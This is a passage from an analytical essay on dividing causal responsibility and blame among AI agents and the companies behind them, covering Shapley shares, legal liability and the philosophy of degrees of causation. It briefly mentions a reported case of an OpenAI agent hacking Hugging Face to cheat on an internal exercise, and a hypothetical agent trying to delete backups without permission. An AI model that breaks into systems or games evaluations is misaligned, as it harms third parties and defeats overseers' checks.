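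The weights would have to describe the companies behind the AI agents, since the law doesn't treat software as at fault. IMDA suggests that the control each company had over the system could matter when the companies divide a loss among themselves. The model developer controls the training, the company that builds the agent controls its permissions and approval steps, and the user controls the instructions. One could compare what each company did with what it could reasonably have done within the area it controlled, though IMDA's working group found it hard to say what level of safeguards is reasonable.

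Such a comparison risks counting the same fault twice. B's baseline already assumes that it should have checked, so if the court also gives B a weight of 3 for failing to check, the duty to check affects both the harm function and the weights. It would be cleaner to use the baseline to set what each agent should have done, and the weights only to reflect how far and how knowingly it fell short.

Ferey and Dehez also suggest choosing the division within the core that gives future wrongdoers the best incentives. This would replace the judgement about fault with a forecast of behaviour. But if Lando and Schweizer are right that good incentives require only that careful parties pay nothing and the others cover the avoidable harm, many different weights would work equally well, and incentives alone would not determine which to use.

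### What the law offers for AI agents

However blame is divided among AI agents, people and companies have to pay for the harm. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and supervised that person carefully. An AI agent is not an employee and has no duties under tort law, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Weil expects this to be difficult because nobody has established what reasonable care means in training and testing such models, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

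California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy but, as Srinivasan points out, leaves open how much each of several companies owes. In October 2026, two US senators announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would expose companies to civil and criminal liability if agents they build or run hack into other systems. Contracts, by contrast, are shifting responsibility from AI providers to their customers, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). One large provider's terms now make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

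Terms like these could make the causal shares irrelevant between a company and its suppliers. If both vendors in the purchasing example used them and a court upheld them, the company would bear the whole 100. But a contract generally does not bind people who never agreed to it, so the shares matter most when an AI agent harms a third party.

IMDA's working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials considered such a case, involving Alice's assistant. Most members thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many incidents. They also saw that the harm might occur even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Ferey and Dehez's framework uses a baseline in which nobody acts wrongfully, so the attributable harm in that situation would be 0, and the cloud provider and its customers would bear their own losses.

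The group therefore also discussed strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. One version would work like joint and several liability within a defined set of companies. After one company had paid the victim, they could use a formula such as the weighted Shapley value to divide the cost among themselves, though IMDA offers no formula and makes no policy recommendations. Members disagreed about strict liability, partly because it could treat a company that invested in safeguards the same as one that didn't.

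Any division of blame requires evidence that may not exist. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that splits a task among so many thousands of subagents that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Some members of IMDA's group doubted that anyone could determine what had gone wrong in such a system, even with access to the code, because the behaviour also depends on training data. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, so that investigators can trace it to a company.

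An investigator could estimate the counterfactual harms by using records of the agents' messages to rerun the agents from a given handoff, if the companies had kept the same model versions and settings. A court that wanted to use Shapley shares would probably need a rule that companies preserve these as well as the messages.

None of these writers names a court or regulator that has adopted Shapley shares, for AI agents or for anyone else. Ferey and Dehez claim only that the formula reproduces the logic of judgments such as *Webb*, whose judges reached their figures without it. An American court that followed the Restatement could apply the same logic to a chain of AI agents without mentioning the Shapley value. It would need the immediate damage at each step and a percentage of responsibility for each company.

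## Whether a fair split of causation is a fair split of blame

Fault weights change how much each agent pays, but the payments still add up to the loss. Blame may not have a fixed total in this way. If two people plan and commit a robbery together, many would say that each is fully to blame, whereas the Shapley value assigns half to each. The axiom that shares must add up to the total makes sense for a bill, but it needs a separate defence as a claim about blame. Some philosophers would object to dividing causation in the first place, because they doubt that one person can be more of a cause than another.

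### Whether causation comes in degrees

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, accept that an act either is a cause or isn't. Suppose a committee needs 51 votes to pass a proposal, and a member with 35 votes and a member with 20 pass it against three members with 15 each. The member with 35 votes isn't more of a cause than the member with 20, because the proposal needed both their votes to pass.

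Degrees arise only when an act belongs to several groups of acts that would each have been enough. Let $c_i$ be the number of coalitions whose actions guarantee the harm whatever the others do, but no longer guarantee it once agent $i$ leaves. Braham and van Hees measure $i$'s contribution by

$$\beta_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_{j\in N}c_j}.$$

This is the Banzhaf index, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. In the salmon pond, the firm that poured 50 units is needed in all three coalitions that kill the fish, and each firm that poured 30 is needed in one. The shares are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

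Treating each firm as a single player, however, can hide differences in how much each firm did. Suppose three firms each pour a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would kill all the fish. Each firm has a share of 1/3. The first firm then buys the third firm's business and pours both toxins. The river receives the same toxins as before, but the two remaining firms now have shares of 1/2 each. Braham and van Hees avoid this by treating every act as a separate player and adding up the shares of each firm's acts, which gives the first firm 2/3 and the second 1/3. When firms pour different amounts of the same substance, Braham and van Hees divide the amounts into equal units, so each firm's share is proportional to the amount it pours.

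| Rule for the salmon pond | Firm that poured 50 | Each firm that poured 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Braham and van Hees, counting firms | 60% | 20% |
| Braham and van Hees, counting units poured | 45.5% | 27.3% |

Counting acts seems right for blame if each act is wrong in itself, but it requires agreement on what counts as one act. If a loss required five tool calls by A and one by B, A would bear 5/6 of the loss, and a redesign that merged A's calls into one would cut its share to 1/2. Braham and van Hees assume there is exactly one appropriate way to divide the acts, which is doubtful for software logs.

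*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) lists Braham and van Hees among the philosophers who treat causal contribution as a matter of degree. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends that view. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* questions it in the ethics of war, where some writers argue that civilians should be exempt from attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Critics of the view also argue that we can explain talk of larger and smaller contributions by other things that vary in amount.

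The Shapley value can still be used despite this criticism, because dollar losses vary in amount, and one can average differences in them without believing that one agent was "more of a cause". But one can no longer easily infer more blame from a larger share. Even a defender of degrees of causation may not want to make that inference, since Demirtas also wrote "Moral Responsibility is Not Proportionate to Causal Responsibility".

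### Blame and the fixed total

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the harm, so the two robbers get 1/2 each. If the robbery had needed ten people, each would get 1/10, so a robber could reduce his blame by planning a crime that needs more accomplices. This is hard to accept as a theory of blame. Braham and van Hees also reject it, although their own causal shares add up to 1. They think a person whose act was only part of the cause may still bear full responsibility.

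Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, drop shares altogether. They assume that people choose autonomously and know what each combination of actions leads to, though not what the others will do. A person is then responsible for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. The person's action was a cause of the harm under the NESS test.
2. The person had an acceptable alternative with a higher *avoidance potential*. This is the number of combinations of the others' actions, counting only those that rational players might choose, in which the person's own action would not be a cause of the harm.

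Suppose two snipers fire at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. If the first had held fire, the victim would still have died, but the first sniper would not have been a cause of the death. Holding fire therefore has an avoidance potential of 1, compared with 0 for firing, so he is responsible, although he would not be under the but-for test.

They apply the same reasoning to herders who ruin a shared pasture. If every herd contributed to the damage, and every herder had an acceptable option of keeping few enough animals not to contribute, then every herder is responsible. The 100 fishermen who emptied their lake would presumably be responsible too, whereas Friedenberg and Halpern's rule gave each a degree of blameworthiness of at most 0.01. That verdict seems closer to what people mean by blame, but the account can't rank the fishermen because it assigns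 no amounts of responsibility.

The best reply in defense of efficiency is that a repair bill is a fixed sum. If two robbers each had to repay everything, the victim would receive twice what was stolen. Joint and several liability already combines liability for the whole with a fixed total, because the shares matter only when the wrongdoers settle with each other. On this reading, a share of 50 is part of a bill and doesn't determine how much blame anyone deserves.

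Cooper's *Collective Responsibility* (1968) raises a different problem, that some responsibility may not be divisible. A tennis club remains the same club when members leave and others join, so a statement about the club need not be equivalent to any statement about its members. Downie agreed in 1969 that something about a collective's actions can't be reduced to its members' actions, but denied that it is moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Responsibility*, nearly all writers on the subject accept collective responsibility as a sum of individual responsibilities, but they disagree about whether there is anything more.

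Braham and van Hees analyse an example of this problem from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three employees decide whether to give up pay for a safety device. They vote separately on three questions, and the plan goes ahead if each question gets a majority.

| Employee | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | Wants the plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
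| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The plan passes although all three employees oppose it. Pettit concludes that the group is responsible and none of its members is. Braham and van Hees answer that the members' responsibility depends on whether they could reasonably have voted against their own beliefs. If so, each could have voted no on everything, and all three are responsible. If not, none of them is.

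The Shapley value gives a similar answer. If each employee's baseline is to vote no on everything, the plan needed all three, and each gets a third. If the baseline is an honest vote, all three were already at their baselines, so there is no attributable harm to divide. Whoever chose the voting rule could then be added as a player, whose baseline is to have the employees vote directly on the plan, and would get the whole share. If three AI reviewers approved a payment by the same procedure, the same question would arise about the company that designed the procedure. Adding a player this way resolves many supposed cases of indivisible responsibility, but it doesn't answer Cooper's point that the club itself may be the one to blame.

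### Equal effects and unequal fault

Symmetry gives equal shares to agents with the same effect on the harm. Braham and van Hees describe soldiers who must obey the highest-ranking officer when officers' orders conflict. A junior officer orders them to execute a prisoner, and a senior officer who is present stays silent. Both the order and the silence were necessary for the death, so each officer's causal share is half. But the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution.

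People also seem to distinguish between making a decision and carrying it out. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants judged a company that made decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it. If an orchestrator chooses a fraudulent supplier and a sub-agent places the order, people might likewise blame the orchestrator more, even when the loss would not have happened without both. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment was about companies.

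A defender of symmetry can reply that the axiom only forbids differences in shares that have no basis in the inputs. Knowledge and intention can be added later through fault weights, and some excuses can be built into the baseline. Braham and van Hees consider a driver who surrenders his car to an armed carjacker. The carjacker then uses it in a bank robbery in which bystanders are hurt. If the robbery needed the car and the driver's baseline is to refuse, he gets a positive share. But nobody could reasonably demand that he refuse, and if his baseline is to surrender the car, he is a null player and gets no share.

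The same correction would excuse a sub-agent that followed an instruction it had no reason to question, but it works only when the excuse is complete. The junior officer had at most a partial excuse, and moving his baseline would remove his whole share. In cases like his, symmetry is a reasonable default for dividing causation but a poor one for dividing blame.

### Attempts that make no difference

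An agent that never changes the harm gets a share of zero, however hard it tried. Suppose the committee's members with 35 and 20 votes support a proposal that will foreseeably hurt a third party, and a member with 15 votes now joins them. The first two already have 55 votes, and only 51 are required. The third can't replace either of them, because even 35 + 15 is only 50, so he is a null player and his share is zero. If a fourth member with 15 votes had also voted yes, the third's Shapley share would have been 1/12, because his votes would have completed a majority with those of the first and fourth members (35 + 15 + 15 = 65).

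Braham and van Hees suggest that the third member may be blameworthy in both cases, since he cast the same vote knowing the same facts, and only luck separates the outcomes. This conflicts with their other paper of the same year, which makes responsibility for an outcome depend on having actually caused it. One can reconcile the two by blaming him for how he voted without holding him responsible for the harm. The same distinction offers a natural defence of the null player axiom, since the axiom concerns shares in a harm that occurred, and the attempt can be judged separately.

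Another reply is to divide the risk instead of the result. If the fourth member had had an even chance of voting yes, the third member's average share would be half of 1/12, or about 4 percent. This makes the shares depend less on luck in how others behave, but an attempt that could never have succeeded still gets a share of zero. For example, an AI agent that tries to delete a company's backups without the necessary permission is a null player in every combination, though its operator would be foolish to ignore the attempt.

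Ordinary judgement doesn't strictly follow the axiom. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) reports that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contributions made no relevant difference to the outcome. The axiom can still suit dividing a bill, since a vendor whose agent did no damage has a strong case for paying nothing, even if the agent behaved badly.

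### Harms that are worse together

Additivity applies only when the total harm is the sum of two harm functions, so it does not imply that two harms together are only as bad as the two taken separately. Losing a list of customers' names may be harmless, and so may losing a list of account numbers, but losing both lets a thief empty the accounts. Because the total harm here is larger than the sum, the investigator has to treat the two leaks as one incident with its own harm function.

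A more serious difficulty concerns the scale. Suppose a loss of 100 would bankrupt the company in the purchasing example, so that it is 25 times as serious as a loss of 20, not 5 times. On a scale of seriousness, A's fault alone counts for 20 and both faults together for 500. The shares are then

$$\varphi_A=20+\tfrac{480}{2}=260,\qquad \varphi_B=\tfrac{480}{2}=240,$$

or 52 and 48 percent, compared with 60 and 40 percent of the money. Both divisions satisfy additivity on their own scale. A court that compensates the company should use money. Someone who wants to know how far each agent contributed to the disaster might prefer the other scale, but would first have to defend the number 500.

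Braham and van Hees reject additivity for causes, and with it the Shapley value. They argue that joining two situations can create an entirely new structure of causes, so there is no reason to expect shares in the joint situation to follow from shares in the separate ones. The objection is fair, but a critic would also have to reject Young's strong monotonicity to avoid Shapley shares. In 2016, Ferey and Dehez adopted Braham and van Hees's game-theoretic approach to overdetermined harms but still used the Shapley value.

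### When one agent got there first

Suppose A publishes the company's price list at 9:00. Competitors copy it within a minute, which costs the company 100. B publishes the same list at 9:05, and would have caused the same loss if A had not been first. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. Either publication alone is enough to cause the loss, so the Shapley value assigns 50 to each agent, as if they had published at the same moment. But most people would say that only A caused the loss.

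Now suppose B checks at 9:05, finds the list already public and does nothing. If we hold the agents' recorded actions fixed, B is a null player and A bears the whole loss. If we hold their policies fixed, B would have published in A's absence, and each is again assigned 50. Neither convention suits both this case and that of the bodyguard who could not outwit the assassin. That case was a reason to hold policies fixed, but doing so here gives the stranger answer.

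Braham and van Hees encounter the same problem in an example with two assassins. One poisons the victim in the morning. The other plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if nobody has used poison, and so never fires. The victim would have died whatever the first assassin did, so the second assassin's plan was sufficient for the death and counts as a cause under the NESS test. Braham and van Hees call this result counterintuitive. They recommend applying the test to a game that represents the order of moves, but leave that game for another occasion.

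Defining the harm function more precisely can often correct the shares. If the harm is "the list was public by 9:04", B's publication never produces it, so A gets the whole share. But the definition can also be too precise. Suppose a harmless scheduling agent had delayed A's publication from 8:59 to 9:00. If the harm is "the list became public at exactly 9:00", the scheduler was as necessary as A and would get half of the blame.

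Timing also fails when the loss builds up gradually. If 30 of the loss occurred before 9:05 and 70 afterwards, A is assigned the 30 and the two agents split the 70 equally, so A's total is 65 and B's is 35. But all the later losses may have come from competitors who had copied A's page. To exclude B, we would have to define the harm as the loss from copies of A's page and check the download records.

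That gives the right answer, but it requires the investigator to know who caused the loss before calculating any share. Using that knowledge is legitimate, because the harm function is an input and should contain what the investigator knows. However, the investigator can't use the Shapley value to find out which of two sufficient causes did the damage. If the records are missing, a 50-50 split divides the uncertainty, and nobody should present it as a finding that both agents caused the loss.

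### What people think of shared responsibility

Psychologists have tested how people judge members of a group, though not with the Shapley value in mind. *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) describes an experiment in which each participant played a game with three computer players. All four players counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, and after each round the participant rated how responsible each player was for the result. Three groups of participants played under different rules for winning, which are given in a poster by Gerstenberg and Lagnado. To win, the four players' errors could add up to at most 6 in one group, the best player could be off by at most 2 in another, and nobody could make any error in the third.

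The ratings depended on the rule, so people took account of how the individual answers combined. The model that fitted best was one by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in which a player's responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+N},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the player's own answer decisive.

The model's predictions show why this result bears on efficiency. When all four players do badly and the team loses, each player's responsibility depends on how many good answers the team needed. If one would have been enough, any player could have changed the outcome alone, so $N=0$ and each has a responsibility of 1. If all four were needed, three others would have had to change first, so $N=3$ and each has a responsibility of 1/4. Each player's Shapley share is 1/4 in both cases.

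| Rule for winning | Chockler and Halpern, each player | Sum | Shapley share, each player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One good answer is enough | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| All four answers must be right | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

People whose judgements follow this model hold each player more responsible when that player alone could have saved the team, and don't treat responsibility as a fixed total. This is evidence against efficiency as a description of ordinary judgement. It isn't a direct comparison, because the other two models on the poster are a simple counterfactual test and a model that matches responsibility to performance, not the Shapley value. The participants also didn't have to divide a bill. Rescaling the model's numbers to add up to 1 makes the two rows identical.

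Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, report three experiments in which people blamed an agent more if its complement succeeded than if its substitute did. The Shapley value can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a company avoids a wrong payment only if at least one of two checkers (substitutes) does its job and a record-keeper (their complement) supplies the correct invoice. The first checker fails. If the record-keeper does its job but the second checker also fails, the loss occurred only because both checkers failed, and the first gets 1/2. If the second checker does its job but the record-keeper fails, the first checker's fault made no difference and it gets 0. The but-for test also predicts more blame in the first case, so the finding supports taking the group's structure into account but doesn't favour either rule over the other.

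Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, extend the structural approach because simple counterfactual tests fail when an outcome has more causes than were needed to produce it, as joint outcomes often do. The same problem motivates the use of the Shapley value. A useful next experiment would have people rate each agent's responsibility for an incident and also divide its cost among the agents. If the ratings added up to more than a fixed total while the payments came close to Shapley shares, that would support treating responsibility and cost division as separate questions.

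### Repair, costs and reproach

Whether an axiom is acceptable depends on what a share is for. The table separates three uses of a share for AI agents.

| Use | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding what to repair | Not needed | Needed, for a fair ranking | Needed, over the failures that might recur | Needed only when combining several kinds of failure |
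| Dividing costs among companies | Needed | A default that fault weights can replace | Needed | Needed if companies could gain by splitting or merging claims |
| Reproach | Usually wrong | Right only for agents equal in knowledge, duty and intention | Wrong for attempts | Unclear, because blame has no obvious unit |

An engineer who wants to prevent the next failure can use the Banzhaf index or the but-for test, because the shares don't need to add up to the total harm. Pre-emption is not an objection for this purpose. B would have published the price list if A had not, so repairing only A would leave the company exposed, and B's share of 50 is a useful warning. The engineer should also look beyond the actual incident, because the agent that lacked permission to delete the backups may have it next month.

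Companies that divide a loss need the efficiency axiom, and a company whose agent changed nothing has good reason to insist on the null player axiom. The companies can agree on fault weights in advance. They should also agree on how to treat pre-emption, because A's vendor will want to count what B would have done, while B's vendor will want to count only what happened.

An agent's causal share of a harm is at most a reason to ask whether it deserves blame, since even an agent with a 90 percent share might have done nothing wrong by any standard one could apply to it. Braham and van Hees hold that degrees of responsibility also depend on initiative, authority, gains from the activity and how voluntary the act was. They think a causal index can distinguish how responsible people are only where their acts are equally culpable or where responsibility just means causal contribution.

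### Whether anyone can reproach an AI agent

Something can cause a harm without being a fit target for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a responsible agent needs certain powers and capacities that normal adults may have, but that non-human animals and very young children are generally thought to lack. A toddler who deletes a file causes the loss as surely as an adult would. On this view, the purchasing agents' shares of 60 and 40 do not settle whether either deserves blame.

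*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) takes a more permissive approach. It adapts Braham and van Hees's framework to AI, keeping both a causal condition and a condition about what the agent knows, although it objects to their use of the NESS test. It assumes, without arguing the point at length, that a system controls its choice among a set of possible actions whenever it is running successfully. If that is enough, present AI agents and much simpler software can easily qualify.

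Braham and van Hees require somewhat more. Their agents can reflect on their beliefs and desires and have some control over what they do, but the formal model requires only that agents choose consistently in pursuit of what they want. A language-model agent that plans a purchase and changes its plan when a supplier is out of stock behaves much as the model requires. The permissive and restrictive views differ on whether it has desires of its own to reflect on, and no measure of causal contribution can settle that question.

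Braham and van Hees describe moral responsibility as a weak incentive that works partly through people's consciences. This is a practical reason for caution about blaming AI agents, because a developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it or restricting its permissions, whether or not it has a conscience. In the triangle game, people readily rated a computer player's responsibility, but they could do so without resenting the computer or expecting it to feel guilt.

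If AI agents aren't fit targets for blame, we can't simply convert their causal shares into blame for their makers. B's 40 percent may reflect an engineer's carelessness, a manager's decision to skip testing, or a flaw that nobody could have found. Each possibility requires its own inquiry into who knew what and who could have acted differently. The engineer and the manager may also have since left the company. Cooper's tennis club is relevant again here, because anyone who wants to blame the company as well as make it pay compensation has to believe that it can deserve blame that its current members don't.
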